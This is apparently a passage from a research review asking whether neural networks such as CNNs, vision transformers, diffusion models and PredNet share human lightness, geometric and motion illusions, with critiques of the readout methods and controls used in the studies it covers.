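A grey patch with a luminance of 0.2 could be a dark surface reflecting 25% of a light of strength 0.8, or a pale one reflecting 80% of a light of strength 0.25. A dark surround makes dim light more likely, and under dim light the patch must be paler to have the same luminance. An observer that estimates reflectance from experience will therefore judge the patch to be lighter on a dark surround. This judgement usually helps in real scenes, but it produces the illusion of simultaneous contrast on a printed page.

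Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, tested this idea well before the work on denoising. They trained networks to predict the reflectance of surfaces in artificial scenes of overlapping shapes under uneven light. The networks made errors like human brightness contrast. They showed White's effect only when the scenes were three-dimensional. This is better evidence for the statistical account than a match with human perception on a few figures, because changing the training scenes changed which illusions the networks showed.

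Training on scenes with depth is not always enough to make a network reproduce human lightness illusions, though. In *A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy*, Patel, Flachot and colleagues trained a modern CNN to estimate the reflectance of every pixel in rendered pictures of geometric objects. They tested it on six kinds of figure and asked people to match the lightness of targets in the same pictures. The network agreed with people in most cases, including simultaneous contrast and several figures with shadows, and it predicted their matches better than three classical models did. It failed to reproduce White's effect and a checkerboard figure, which both involve assimilation, where people's judgements of a target shift towards the lightness of its neighbours.

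That is still an improvement on an earlier reflectance network by Murray, Brainard and colleagues, which failed on several illusions and did poorly on pictures unlike its training images (*An intrinsic image network evaluated as a model of human lightness perception*). But estimating reflectance well doesn't require doing it as people do. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination* that such networks achieve lightness constancy (judging a surface correctly under changing light) differently from human observers.

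When Murray's group trained the same network to clean up blurry or distorted images instead, the illusions went away, according to York University's *How AI is helping York academics understand human vision*. The article concludes that the illusion appears only when an AI is trying to make sense of what it sees. That is too strong, because Gomez-Villa's small networks only cleaned up images and still shifted White's effect in the human direction. Capacity may explain the difference, since the article adds that a system that is too powerful may stop being fooled, and the 17-layer network behaved that way.

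In *A Unified Account of Lightness Illusions via Edge-Based Reconstruction of Natural Images*, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reconstruct photographs from their edges alone, filling in the surfaces between them. The networks reproduced a wide range of lightness illusions, including complex ones that researchers had taken as evidence that people work out the lighting and three-dimensional layout of a scene. The result weakens that argument because it shows that a network can make the same errors without explicitly estimating the lighting, but it doesn't show whether people do so too.

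In an earlier stage of the project, Saha and Alvarez (2024), in *Evaluating the Role of Edge-to-Surface Reconstruction as a Unifying Explanation*, had 59 people match the brightness of discs in dark or light haze, and compared them with a U-Net, a CNN that condenses an image into coarse maps and then expands it again. The network's errors on the discs were consistent with the human illusion. It also reproduced several other illusions, including a Kanizsa square, provided that edges were present and the illusory surface was either lighter than its surroundings on every side or darker on every side.

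White's effect does not meet that condition, because a grey bar in a black stripe is lighter than the black above and below it but darker than the white on either side. White's effect is therefore a hard case for filling-in, as well as the figure that best separates assimilation from contrast. Success on hazy discs gives little reason to expect success on White's effect.

White's effect has no agreed explanation in people either. *An Evolutionary Hypothesis for White's Illusion* (2026) proposes that vision applies a roughly constant percentage correction for the background. Its participants adjusted a picture to make the patches look constant. They chose different percentages, but the average hardly changed with the brightness of the background. Lerer, Supèr and Keil (2021), in *Dynamic decorrelation as a unifying principle*, model many brightness illusions with a filter that reduces redundancy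 among edges. The filter adapts to each picture, so it does not have to learn the statistics of many photographs first. If a model like this can make the same errors as people, the errors alone don't show that an observer learned them from natural scenes.

### Diffusion models

The recent work with generative models puts the statistical account to a more demanding test, because these models learn the statistics of photographs in far more detail. *The Art of Deception*, a later study by Gomez-Villa and others, ran the image generator Stable Diffusion backwards. Run this way, the model uses its own noise estimates to turn a picture gradually into noise:

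*z*<sub>t</sub> = √*a*<sub>t</sub> × *z*<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − *a*<sub>t</sub>) × *ε*<sub>t</sub>

Here *z*<sub>0</sub> is the model's code for the original picture, *ε*<sub>t</sub> is the noise estimated at step *t*, and *a*<sub>t</sub> falls with each step, so that less of the picture remains. A natural photograph should end up as random noise. An illusion figure is out of distribution, and the study proposes that the model distorts it to look more like a photograph. In simultaneous contrast, two identical squares came to differ in brightness over the steps, and the one on the white background became darker, as people see it.

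To measure this on a large scale, the study used BRI3L, which contains 22,366 grey pictures of five types with the darker-looking regions marked. A model scored a point if the marked region became darker, with stricter thresholds requiring more darkening:

| Method | Any darkening | Stricter (0.9) | Strictest (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODOG | 72% | 57% | 37% |
| Small noise-removal CNN | 71% | 0% | 0% |
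| Stable Diffusion's image compressor alone | 73% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Diffusion, 5 steps | 99.9% | 91% | 44% |
| Diffusion, 10 steps | 100% | 99% | 84% |

The loosest threshold is too easy to be informative, since the image compressor reaches 73% without any diffusion. Even the stricter scores are based on the region that should look darker, so a process that darkened the whole picture would do well on them. The drifting squares are better evidence of an illusion, because uniform darkening would leave them equal.

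The study also used colour figures from three collections that other researchers had built for questioning vision-language models. The ten-step diffusion model matched people on 90 to 100% of these pictures. The small noise-removal network matched them on only 14 to 33%, so its earlier success on a handful of textbook figures did not carry over. The study notes that its method cannot measure small targets, because running the model backwards destroys them.

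It then used a diffusion model to make new illusions. As the model generated each picture, a program placed identical patches in it and steered the picture to make the patches look different. Fifteen people judged 40 of these pictures and 40 controls made without the steering. They called the patches different in 64% of the steered pictures and 13% of the controls. Because the pictures had never appeared in a textbook or a training set, this was a real prediction about people. But the classical models ODOG and CIWAM, which use fixed filters, also predicted stronger illusions as the steering increased, so the pictures may not show anything about human vision that those models had missed.

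Ranka and Chopra found differences in activity that didn't reach the output pixels. The effect was at least medium-sized in all six denoising models they tested and weaker in three networks trained for other tasks. Because the six included both CNN-based models and a transformer, they attribute the effect mainly to training on denoising.

Ranka and Chopra also switched off 140 channels (separate maps of activity in one layer) that responded differently to the two identical regions. This cut the difference in a later layer by 44%, compared with 5% for random sets of the same size, so those channels helped to cause the later difference. In grey figures, activity in some layers followed the predictions of FLODOG, a relative of ODOG, with rank correlations of 0.78 for simultaneous contrast and 0.70 for the Hermann grid. These were the highest correlations from many combinations of layer and noise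 level, and a fixed filter model already handles both illusions. Across the 35 colour figures the average correlation was about zero, which they had expected because FLODOG models only brightness.

Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested the premise behind all this, that generators and people have similar expectations about images. Fukiage altered part of a picture and measured how much the change increased a model's error in predicting the picture from a noisy version:

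*u* = error on the altered picture − error on the original

People rated how natural the same pictures looked. One set used the Thatcher illusion, in which the eyes and mouth of a face are flipped. The change looks grotesque when the face is upright but is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. The other set used rendered scenes in which Fukiage mirrored the shadows, the reflections or a central object, which made the lighting inconsistent. Across 25 image and video generators, the highest correlation between *u* and the drop in human ratings was 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes. The leading models' responses to altered features were also much stronger in upright faces than in inverted ones.

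This supports the idea that training on images can teach a model some human-like expectations about lighting. It doesn't test whether those expectations make the model misjudge a grey patch, because none of the pictures involved a brightness match. The models also differed from people in some cases. People still noticed small mismatches in the colour of a reflection when the models' response had declined, and deleting a shadow could lower a model's error even though it made the scene physically unnatural.

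## Do networks misjudge length, size, tilt and edges as people do?

Networks come closest to people in their errors about tilt, while the results for length, size and illusory edges conflict. Brightness illusions are easy to look for in a network that outputs a picture, because researchers can read the brightness of each pixel. Length and tilt aren't properties of single pixels, so researchers studying geometric illusions have to extract them from activity across a whole layer, and different ways of doing this have given different answers.

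### Length and size

Ward tested VGG19 on four figures. The network's choice was the test item whose activity in the last layer before the labels was closest to the figure's. People recruited online did a similar matching task. For the Müller-Lyer figure, Ward varied the length and direction of the line, the length of the fins and the stroke width.

| Figure | People | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer, arrowheads | 16% too short | 37% too short |
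| Müller-Lyer, tails | 22% too long | 5% too short |
| Ebbinghaus, large discs around the target | 8% too small | 49% too large |
| Ebbinghaus, small discs around the target | 9% too large | 59% too large |
| Ponzo, upper bar | 24% too long | No estimate |
| Vertical-horizontal, upright line | 1% too long | No estimate |

The sentence reporting VGG19's two Müller-Lyer results uses the word "outward" for both versions of the figure. Ward's conclusion that the network shows the illusion is consistent with the results only if the 37% result is for the version with arrowheads.

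On that reading, the two versions differ by 38 percentage points for people and 32 for VGG19. The network's results look like the human ones shifted down by about 24 points, which would make the human errors 40% and 2% too short. The readout could easily cause such a shift, because it compares a line that has fins with plain lines. None of the plain lines produces the same activity as the line with fins, so the closest match may have the wrong length. If this error is about the same for both versions, subtracting one result from the other cancels it. That would explain why VGG19 ranks the two versions as people do but gets both lengths wrong.

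A line with crossed fins could measure the shift, since it has fins but causes no illusion in people. A plain line would match itself exactly, so it could not be used for this. Even the 32-point difference may come partly from the total extent of the figures.

VGG19 also ranked the two Ebbinghaus figures as people do, with a difference of 10 points compared with 17 for people. Ward counts this as only a limited success because both estimates were so far above the true size. But the Müller-Lyer estimates were also shifted, so the results for the two illusions differ less than a verdict of "illusion" for one and "no illusion" for the other suggests.

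The Ponzo test was inconclusive because the readout failed to measure length in that figure. The network's choices did not change with the length of the test line in a way that allowed Ward to estimate a point of subjective equality. The vertical-horizontal figure had the same problem. Ward suggests that a network might show the Ponzo illusion if it learned to recognize objects in three dimensions or to navigate.

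Ward repeated the tests with two other CNNs, VGG16 and InceptionV3, and found that deeper networks behaved more like people on most figures. On the Müller-Lyer figure, InceptionV3 did not differ significantly from people. However, this test compared how steeply the choices changed with the length of the test line, and two observers could match on that even if the illusion affected them quite differently.

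Later studies also found length and size illusions mainly in deep layers. Biscione and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zhang, Li and Yoshida that found the Müller-Lyer illusion in the higher layers of VGG-19 and ResNet-101. Jang and Sinha studied contextual size illusions, which include the Delboeuf, Ebbinghaus, Ponzo and Müller-Lyer figures, in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The illusion appeared when decoders estimated size from deep layers, but not in the activity at the target's location.

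These two findings are compatible. Each unit in a deep layer responds to a large part of the picture, so a decoder can pick up information about the surroundings along with the target, even if the response at the target's location stays the same. In that case, the illusion may arise only when the decoder combines the units, which the network itself may never do in the same way. Jang and Sinha describe their results as preliminary and give no effect sizes or results for individual figures.

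### Decoders trained on scrambled figures

The broadest test of size illusions comes from *MindSet*, Biscione and colleagues' toolbox of images for 30 findings from the psychology of vision. In the March 2026 version, they tested 15 networks on nine of these findings. Only three of the nine were size illusions: the Müller-Lyer, the Ebbinghaus and the Jastrow. In the Jastrow illusion, two identical curved segments lie one above the other, and the lower one looks longer.

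Every convolutional and linear layer of every network had its own decoder, trained on scrambled versions of the figures. A scrambled Müller-Lyer figure has the same line and fins, but the fins are scattered away from the line. The decoder learns to estimate the line's length while ignoring the fins, and is then tested with the fins attached. This is a better control than training on a plain line because the scrambled figures contain all the parts of the test figure.

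For their main results, Biscione and colleagues used the layer in each network that showed the largest difference between the two versions of a figure. By this measure, most networks did not show the Müller-Lyer illusion, and the Ebbinghaus results were mixed. Most networks did estimate the lower Jastrow segment to be larger, although some of the estimates were absurdly large.

When all layers are included, however, most decoders failed on the intact figures, and some estimated negative sizes. The most plausible Müller-Lyer estimates came from the ViTs, including DeiT, a variety that needs less training data. In the middle layers of the largest DeiT, the decoders overestimated the line with tails and underestimated the line with arrowheads, as people do. In the last layer, both estimates were far below the true length.

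ResNeXt, a CNN, gave some of the more reasonable estimates for the Ebbinghaus figure. The smaller of its two versions distinguished best between large and small surrounding discs, but its error ran opposite to people's, since it overestimated the target's size among large discs. The Jastrow illusion no longer appeared systematically.

The two sets of results differ because of how the layers were chosen. A decoder that has broken down can produce a huge difference between two figures, so choosing the layer with the largest difference tends to select bad decoders. Biscione and colleagues call this method uninformative and say they used it because it is customary in the field. They also warn against relying on statistical significance, since thousands of nearly identical drawings make even tiny differences significant.

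The failures are hard to interpret too. Biscione and colleagues suspect that the decoders may have been too simple or had too little training, so the failures are weak evidence against an illusion. The results do show that doing well on other comparisons with the brain is a poor guide to whether a network shows these illusions. Thirteen of the 15 networks scored high on Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with brain recordings and behaviour.

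### Slant

The evidence is better for slant, partly because researchers have an explanation that predicts which way the errors should go. People notice a small change in slant more easily when a line is nearly vertical or horizontal than when it is diagonal. Vertical and horizontal edges are also the most common ones in natural scenes. Benjamin, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *Shared visual illusions between humans and artificial neural networks*, looked for the same pattern in AlexNet, an early CNN trained to name objects. They measured how much the activity *f* in a layer changes with a small change in slant *θ*:

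*J*(*θ*) = | ∂*f* / ∂*θ* |²

This sensitivity was highest near vertical and horizontal, as it is in people. It followed the square of each slant's frequency in natural images, as theory predicts for a system that devotes limited resources to the inputs it receives most often.

Uneven sensitivity can lead to systematic errors. Photographs contain more small angles than large ones, and Benjamin and colleagues found that VGG16 was more sensitive to small angles between crossing lines. Suppose two lines cross at 20 degrees, and noise makes the network's activity compatible with any angle from 18 to 24 degrees. The range extends further above 20 degrees than below it because the network distinguishes larger angles less finely. An estimate at the midpoint, 21 degrees, would be too wide.

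People also see acute angles as wider than they are, which is one proposed explanation for the Zöllner illusion. Short strokes cross each long line at an acute angle, and seeing that angle as wider makes the long line seem to tilt away from the strokes. In the related Hering illusion, two straight parallel lines seem to bend where they cross a fan of radiating lines.

To test both figures, Benjamin and colleagues trained a decoder on VGG16 to estimate the slant at every pixel, using tens of thousands of drawings of crossing curves. Along the lines of both figures, the decoder's errors went in the same direction as people's. This decoder probably worked better than those in *MindSet* because its training drawings resembled the test figures. But some angles may have been more common than others in those drawings, which could bias the decoder independently of VGG16. Training the same decoder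 on a network with random weights would show how much of the error came from VGG16's training.

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, later tested where the uneven sensitivity comes from. Two CNNs, VGG16 and ResNet18, and a ViT were more sensitive near vertical and horizontal, but the same networks with random weights were not. Networks trained on photographs turned by 45 degrees became more sensitive to diagonals and less sensitive to vertical and horizontal. Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, also trace such biases to the uneven statistics of the training images.

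This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the effect changed with it. But some sensitivity to vertical and horizontal remained after training on the rotated photographs, and Benjamin and colleagues traced part of it to the way some CNNs pool activity over a rectangular grid. They found no such leftover effect for colour when they shifted all the hues in the training photographs, and the network's sensitivity to hue shifted too.

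The usual explanation for uneven sensitivity in people is that the brain has limited resources. The networks had no internal noise and more units than pixels, so Benjamin and colleagues looked for another cause. They trained a very simple network to copy patches of photographs:

*X̂* = *WX*

Here *X* is the patch, *X̂* is the copy and *W* is the table of weights. To copy perfectly, *W* must leave every patch unchanged, so it would be equally sensitive to every feature. But the network learned each component of the patches at a rate proportional to that component's standard deviation. It learned the most variable components first and was still more sensitive to them when training stopped. So a network can end up with the same uneven sensitivity as people without the limits that supposedly cause it in the brain.

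The training task can also matter. Benjamin and colleagues point out in the 2019 study that a network whose labels depended on angles near 45 degrees would become especially sensitive to those angles, even if they were rare.

In *Brain-like illusion produced by Skye's Oblique Grating in deep neural networks*, Zhang, Yoshida and Li (2024) tested apparent slant with a variant of the café wall. Four level bars carry small black and white diamonds that make them look tilted. The researchers made 144 versions with 12 colours, six diamond widths and two arrangements of the diamonds. They had 23 people turn a set of plain bars until the slants matched. The average settings were small, from zero to 0.8 degrees. The researchers classed the 89 figures with averages below 0.4 degrees as "no illusion" and the other 55 as "illusion".

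They then trained eight CNNs to sort pictures of bars that really were tilted into the same two groups. The dividing line was 0.4 degrees, a rise of about 4 pixels over a bar 560 pixels long. All eight networks sorted more than 90% of new tilted pictures correctly. On the illusion figures, whose bars were level, ResNet101 agreed with people most often, putting 90.28% of the figures in the same group as they did. VGG19 agreed least often, at 61.81%, and the other six fell between 74.31% and 88.20%.

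VGG19 scored 61.81%, which is what it would get by answering "no illusion" every time (89 of 144). The other seven networks beat that, and did significantly better than copies trained on shuffled labels. But a network could score well without misjudging slant. For five colours, mostly greens and yellows, people's settings stayed below 0.4 degrees at every diamond width. For the other seven colours, they stayed below 0.4 degrees when the diamonds were 9 or 10 pixels wide. A rule based only on colour and width would sort nearly all the figures correctly. If the tilted training pictures kept those colours and diamonds, the networks could have learned this rule.

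The scores also don't account for direction. Zhang and colleagues averaged the absolute values of people's settings, so a network that represented every bar as tilted the wrong way could still be scored as correct. A decoder that estimated the signed angle would have avoided this problem.

Zhang and colleagues locate the effect in early layers because the activity for an illusion figure was closest there to the activity for the matching tilted picture. They connect this with the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. However, a bar tilted by less than one degree has almost the same local edges as a level bar, so we would expect similar activity in early layers even without an illusion.

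The classic tilt illusion is a harder test to pass by accident. In people, a striped surround turned by about 20 degrees makes the inner stripes appear to slant away from it, while one turned by 70 to 80 degrees makes them appear to slant slightly towards it. A network would have to reproduce both the reversal and the difference in strength. Biscione and colleagues provide figures for this test but didn't run it. They cite a 2020 study by Linsley and others in which a recurrent network, which feeds activity back into itself over several steps, showed a tilt illusion after learning to detect contours.

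### Depth and occlusion

Some explanations of geometric illusions assume that the observer sees depth in a flat drawing. On the standard account of the Ponzo illusion, the converging lines look like railway tracks running into the distance, so the upper bar seems further away and therefore longer. This explanation should not apply to a network that does not infer depth from the drawing.

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested whether CNNs are sensitive to depth in drawings. People can quickly find a box among boxes turned another way, but they are much slower when the same difference in lines appears in a flat pattern. In terms of distances between images, the two boxes should be further apart than the two flat patterns:

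(*d*<sub>boxes</sub> − *d*<sub>flat</sub>) / (*d*<sub>boxes</sub> + *d*<sub>flat</sub>)

The index is positive for people. In VGG-16 it was near zero or negative in every layer, and four other trained CNNs also failed the test. Biscione and colleagues later got the same negative result with their 15 networks, and some ResNeXts mostly showed the opposite effect to people. These results make Ward's failure to find a Ponzo illusion less surprising, although Ward's readout was too poor to confirm that the illusion was absent.

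The CNNs tested by Jacob and colleagues also failed to represent one object as lying behind another. They did better on other properties related to size. After training, the distance between VGG-16's representations of two lines in its later layers depended more on the ratio of the lines' lengths than on the difference in pixels. This resembles Weber's law, which says that the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the size of the things compared. A VGG-16 with random weights did not show this. Biscione and colleagues consider the test weak because it did not check whether the ratio was constant. They also note that no reliable effect appeared for brightness.

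Even with random weights, a network was sensitive to the relative size of two parts. If a later study of the Ebbinghaus illusion finds that a network judges a disc's size relative to its neighbours, training on photographs may have had little to do with it, so an untrained copy of the network would be a useful control.

### Illusory edges

In a Kanizsa figure, people see edges where the picture has none. *Abutting Grating Illusion* (2022) describes another way to produce these illusory edges, using two sets of parallel lines that meet but don't line up. People see a border where the sets meet. In brain recordings, about a third of the cells in V2, the second visual area of the cortex, responded to illusory edges. Far fewer cells in V1, the first area, responded, and they did so later and more weakly.

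The conflict over CNNs began with a 2018 paper by Baker and colleagues, "Deep convolutional networks do not perceive illusory contours." They used a method in which the experimenter adds random specks to a figure, asks an observer to classify its shape many times, and works out which specks tend to change the answer. Specks along the illusory edges influence people's answers, as if real edges were there. Baker and colleagues found no such influence on the network's answers.

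*Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) accepts this difference in behaviour but calls the conclusion too strong, because a network could fill in an edge internally without using it to classify the shape. The paper therefore compares the network's internal activity for fragments that line up into a shape with its activity for the same kind of fragments in disorder. Only the aligned fragments should produce strong illusory edges. The paper concludes that networks trained on natural scenes do complete shapes in this sense.

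The two results can both be right because they test different things. The first test is whether illusory edges affect the network's answer, and the second is whether the network represents aligned fragments more like a whole shape. The second is easier to pass, because a network might respond to the alignment without representing anything in the gaps. People report seeing an edge in the gap itself, so an effect at that location would match the illusion more closely.

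Feedback may explain why some networks show illusory contours. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021) reports them in a recurrent network with predictive coding, in which later layers send predictions back to earlier ones. This fits the earlier result of Salvatella and colleagues, whose network found far fewer Kanizsa shapes without its top-down pathway. But that pathway worked in a single forward pass, so not every version of the effect requires recurrence. Both networks were also trained with aims other than naming objects, which may matter as much as their architecture.

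A network that succeeds on Kanizsa figures may still fail on figures made of abutting lines, which have no notched discs to suggest a shape. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (2025) proposes a design based on biological vision specifically for abutting-line figures.

### CNNs and vision transformers

A ViT can relate distant parts of a picture from its first layer, so it might respond differently from a CNN to fins, surrounding discs or converging lines. Very few studies have tested this directly. Ward, Jacob and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues tested only CNNs.

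*MindSet* offers the most direct comparison of ViTs and CNNs on geometric figures, but it covers only three. The ViTs gave the most plausible lengths for the Müller-Lyer figure, while the CNNs gave the most plausible sizes for the other two. However, the networks differed in training as well as design. The ResNets learned from ImageNet alone, the ResNeXts also learned from about a billion Instagram pictures, and some ViTs learned from huge collections of captioned web images. The Müller-Lyer result may therefore reflect training data rather than design. Training several copies of a CNN and a ViT on the same photographs would separate the two effects.

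Benjamin and colleagues (2022) found broadly the same pattern of sensitivity to slant in CNNs and ViTs, but they used striped patches, not illusion figures. *Orientation bias and abstraction in working memory* (2025) also compares the two, using 144 natural objects in 16 orientations. Ranka and Chopra studied diffusion models of both designs, but compared them on colour and brightness. Vision-language models often contain a ViT, but their replies also depend on the language model.

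### Which effects recur

| Effect | Evidence for a human-like result | Evidence against, or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Finer sensitivity near vertical and horizontal | Benjamin and colleagues in AlexNet; Benjamin and colleagues in two CNNs and a ViT | Part of the effect comes from network design |
| Zöllner and Hering | Benjamin and colleagues, with a decoder on VGG16 | No human measurements on the same figures |
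| Müller-Lyer | Ward, with distances between feature vectors | Biscione and colleagues, with decoders on most networks |
| Ebbinghaus | Ward, for the order of the two figures only | Biscione and colleagues, with mixed and sometimes reversed results |
| Ponzo | None for this figure on its own | Ward could not obtain an estimate |
| Kanizsa-type edges | Internal activity, and networks with feedback | The answers of the CNN tested by Baker and colleagues |

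The clearest recurring result is that networks are more sensitive to small differences in tilt near vertical and horizontal. This appears in several networks without any decoder, and it changes when the training images change. The failure to represent depth in line drawings also recurs, across CNNs and ViTs and in two separate sets of experiments.

Results for the length and size illusions depend much more on the readout. A 2022 study cited by Biscione and colleagues found the Müller-Lyer illusion in ResNet-101's higher layers. When Biscione and colleagues tested ResNet-101 with decoders, it was not among the networks that gave the most plausible lengths. The two studies may have used different weights as well as different figures, so the simplest way to find out why they disagree would be to apply both readouts to the same copy of ResNet-101, with the same drawings.

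## Do networks share human illusions of motion?

Some networks predict or detect motion in still pictures that people see as moving. But the effect can vanish or reverse when researchers retrain the network, remove the figure's colour or change the simulated eye movements. Researchers dispute the readout less here than for illusions of length and size, because most of these networks output either a video frame or a map of optical flow.

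Most of the experiments use the rotating snakes illusion. Each ring repeats a sequence of black, blue, white and yellow segments, and people see it turn from black towards blue. A grey version, with dark grey in place of blue and light grey in place of yellow, also works on people. The illusion is strongest when people move their eyes or blink. A symmetrical arrangement of the same segments looks still, so it makes a good control image.

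### How PredNet came to predict rotation

Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain handles its input. On this theory, higher areas of the cortex constantly predict the activity of lower ones, and the lower areas send back only the difference between the prediction and what actually arrives. PredNet, the video network that Watanabe and colleagues tested, copies this arrangement in four layers. Each layer goes through the same steps for every frame:

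1. Its recurrent units, which keep a record of earlier frames, combine that record with the latest errors and with signals from the layer above, and predict the layer's next input.
2. The layer subtracts this prediction from the input that arrives.
3. It passes the difference up to the next layer.

The lowest layer receives the video, so it predicts the next frame. If it predicts a brightness of 0.6 for a pixel and the actual brightness is 0.8, it passes only the difference, 0.2, to the layer above. Watanabe and colleagues trained PredNet to reduce these errors, using about 530,000 frames from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps.

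After 20 copies of a still picture, the right prediction is another copy, but PredNet predicted that the ring would turn slightly in the direction that people report. PredNet could predict which way a real propeller was turning after 40,000 training frames, but the illusory rotation appeared only after about 400,000.

Control pictures with the same shapes and colours produced almost no rotation. In a picture with four rings, two of which seem to people to turn clockwise and two anticlockwise, PredNet's predicted motion matched the perceived direction for all four. A drift of the whole picture would be unlikely to produce that result. The movement was tiny, however, averaging 0.081 pixels between two predicted frames, compared with 0.013 for the control.

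Watanabe and colleagues attributed the illusion to predictive coding because a network built on that theory had made the same error as people after learning only from ordinary video. Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021), in *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, explain how the illusion might arise. Certain patterns usually accompany movement in everyday scenes. When a still figure shares their properties, the brain predicts movement, and people perceive the prediction instead of the picture.

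The 2018 experiment did not include a video-prediction network of another design, so it could not separate the effect of predictive coding from that of training on video in general. Watanabe and colleagues suggest testing such networks. They also point out that people would hardly ever see all four rings turn at once, and that the speed people see varies from moment to moment. PredNet may differ from people in these respects partly because it has no equivalent of the sharp centre and blurred edge of human vision.

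### Ten retrained copies

Kirubeswaran and Storrs first repeated the test on a newer PredNet from the same group, which had corrected an error in the training data. They then trained ten copies from different starting weights, using the same videos but twice as many frames.

| Figure | What people see | The group's own PredNet | Ten retrained copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating snakes, colour | Anticlockwise rotation | Anticlockwise | 4 anticlockwise, 1 clockwise, 5 weak or no rotation |
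| Rotating snakes, grey | Anticlockwise rotation | No rotation | No rotation in any copy |
| Symmetrical control | No motion | No rotation | No rotation in any copy |
| Fraser-Wilcox, colour | Clockwise rotation | Clockwise | 4 clockwise, 4 anticlockwise |

The control shows that the copies respond to something about the asymmetrical sequence of colours. But training does not seem to determine the direction of the motion. Five copies produced rotation in the snakes, four of them in the direction people see. If the directions were random, four or more of the five would match people 19% of the time. On the Fraser-Wilcox figure, the copies split evenly between the two directions.

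People also vary in how they see the illusion, so variation between copies does not by itself distinguish them from people. In the 1979 study that introduced the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, 41% of participants saw no motion, saw it go the opposite way or saw it alternate. The copies differ more clearly from people on the grey figure, which creates the illusion for people but not for any of the copies. In case the copies had failed because grey pictures were unfamiliar, Kirubeswaran and Storrs trained ten more on grey video, and these predicted no rotation either.

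They also looked in PredNet for the processes that might cause the illusion in people. In macaques, motion-sensitive cells respond sooner to segments with higher contrast, which could mimic movement from one segment to the next. PredNet's units showed no such difference in timing. A second test used bars that shade from one colour to another. In people, the brightness of the two ends determines which way such a bar seems to drift, whatever the background. The original PredNet always predicted motion towards the end that contrasted more with the background.

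When Kirubeswaran and Storrs showed the original network only two neighbouring segments, it mostly predicted motion in the direction humans see, but the retrained copies did not. For the black and blue pair, three copies predicted significant motion in one direction and three in the other. A copy's response to the pairs also did not indicate how it would respond to the whole figure.

PredNet may not be representing motion at all when it reproduces the rotating snakes illusion. Kirubeswaran and Storrs suggest that the network may preserve low-contrast parts of an image less well as it predicts further ahead. A gradient would then fade from one end, and the optical flow program would register the fading as movement. They admit that this explanation fits the rotating snakes less easily than it fits a plain gradient, and that it doesn't explain why PredNet fails with grey figures.

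The copies that predicted video better had a slight tendency to predict less illusory motion. Similarly, brightness illusions nearly disappeared in the most accurate noise-removal network. If illusory motion were a by-product of predicting well, we would expect the better predictors to show more of it. Kirubeswaran and Storrs conclude that predictive coding, at least as implemented in PredNet, does not reliably produce human-like illusory motion.

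### Motion detectors without prediction

Prediction may not be necessary either. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity in Arrays*, explain the illusion with standard motion detectors that learn nothing. A detector of this kind compares two neighbouring points at two moments:

response = (left point earlier × right point now) − (right point earlier × left point now)

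A positive response indicates motion to the right. As an invented example of how a still pattern can set off such detectors, suppose the screen has a uniform brightness of 1, and then a pattern appears whose brightness climbs from 0 to 1 in four steps of 0.25 before dropping straight back to 0. Both points that a detector compares had a brightness of 1 earlier, so each response equals the brightness on the right minus the brightness on the left. The four small steps give +0.25 each and the drop gives −1, so the responses add up to zero.

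Now suppose a detector's response cannot exceed 0.5 in either direction. The small steps still add up to +1, but the drop contributes only −0.5. The total is +0.5, which signals rightward motion even though the pattern has not moved.

Bach and Atala-Gérard's model applies a limit of this kind before adding up the detectors' responses. It has no adjustable settings, and it works both when the pattern appears and when an eye movement shifts it. It also predicts that for certain shades of grey the rings will seem to turn weakly the other way, as people report. PredNet could not be tested on this reversal because it predicts no rotation for the grey figure.

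### Figures designed with a network's help

A stronger test of PredNet is to use it to find new illusions and then show them to people. Sinapayen and Watanabe built a program that searches for illusions by artificial evolution. Small networks draw patterns, PredNet predicts what each pattern will do next, and an optical flow program measures the predicted motion. The program keeps the drawings that score best, alters them at random and repeats the process.

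The program reinvented two designs by Kitaoka, who created the rotating snakes: a variant of the Fraser-Wilcox illusion and a pattern called the medaka school. In March 2025, Sinapayen and Watanabe showed ten pictures to 293 people online and asked whether they saw motion, what kind and how strong. Two pictures were well-known human designs, seven were candidate illusions from the program and one was a control with no predicted motion. Apart from the medaka pattern and the control, they used the first pictures to pass a fixed score rather than choosing the ones that looked best to them. They report that people saw motion in the new figures.

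Like the illusions made by a diffusion model, these pictures tested a prediction about people, but the scoring didn't rely on PredNet alone. Large predicted motion was a poor guide to whether people would see motion, and some early pictures with predicted motion looked still to everyone who saw them. Sinapayen and Watanabe adjusted the scoring by trial and error, using features that most human-made motion illusions share. In the final version, 70% of the score depended on how well the motion arrows lined up and 30% on their strength. They also limited the drawings to concentric rings whose patterns point in alternate directions, much like the rotating snakes.

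Some of the success may therefore come from human knowledge of what makes a good motion illusion. Running the same program with an untrained PredNet, or with Bach and Atala-Gérard's detectors, would show how much the trained network added.

Four of the figures were black and white and came from a PredNet trained on grey video. So PredNets can predict motion in some grey pictures, and the failure Kirubeswaran and Storrs found concerns the grey rotating snakes in particular.

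Other work by Watanabe's group suggests that PredNet's response is at least selective. Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022), in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images using predictive deep*, gave PredNet 1,500 images, and its predictions clearly separated motion illusions from ordinary photographs and paintings. Kobayashi and Watanabe (2021), in *Artificial Perception Meets Psychophysics, Revealing a Fundamental Law of Illusory Motion*, varied the brightness of three- and four-colour patterns and measured the effect on people and networks. Such studies can test whether the size of the error changes as it does in people, but only for the particular copy of PredNet they use.

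### Networks that measure motion

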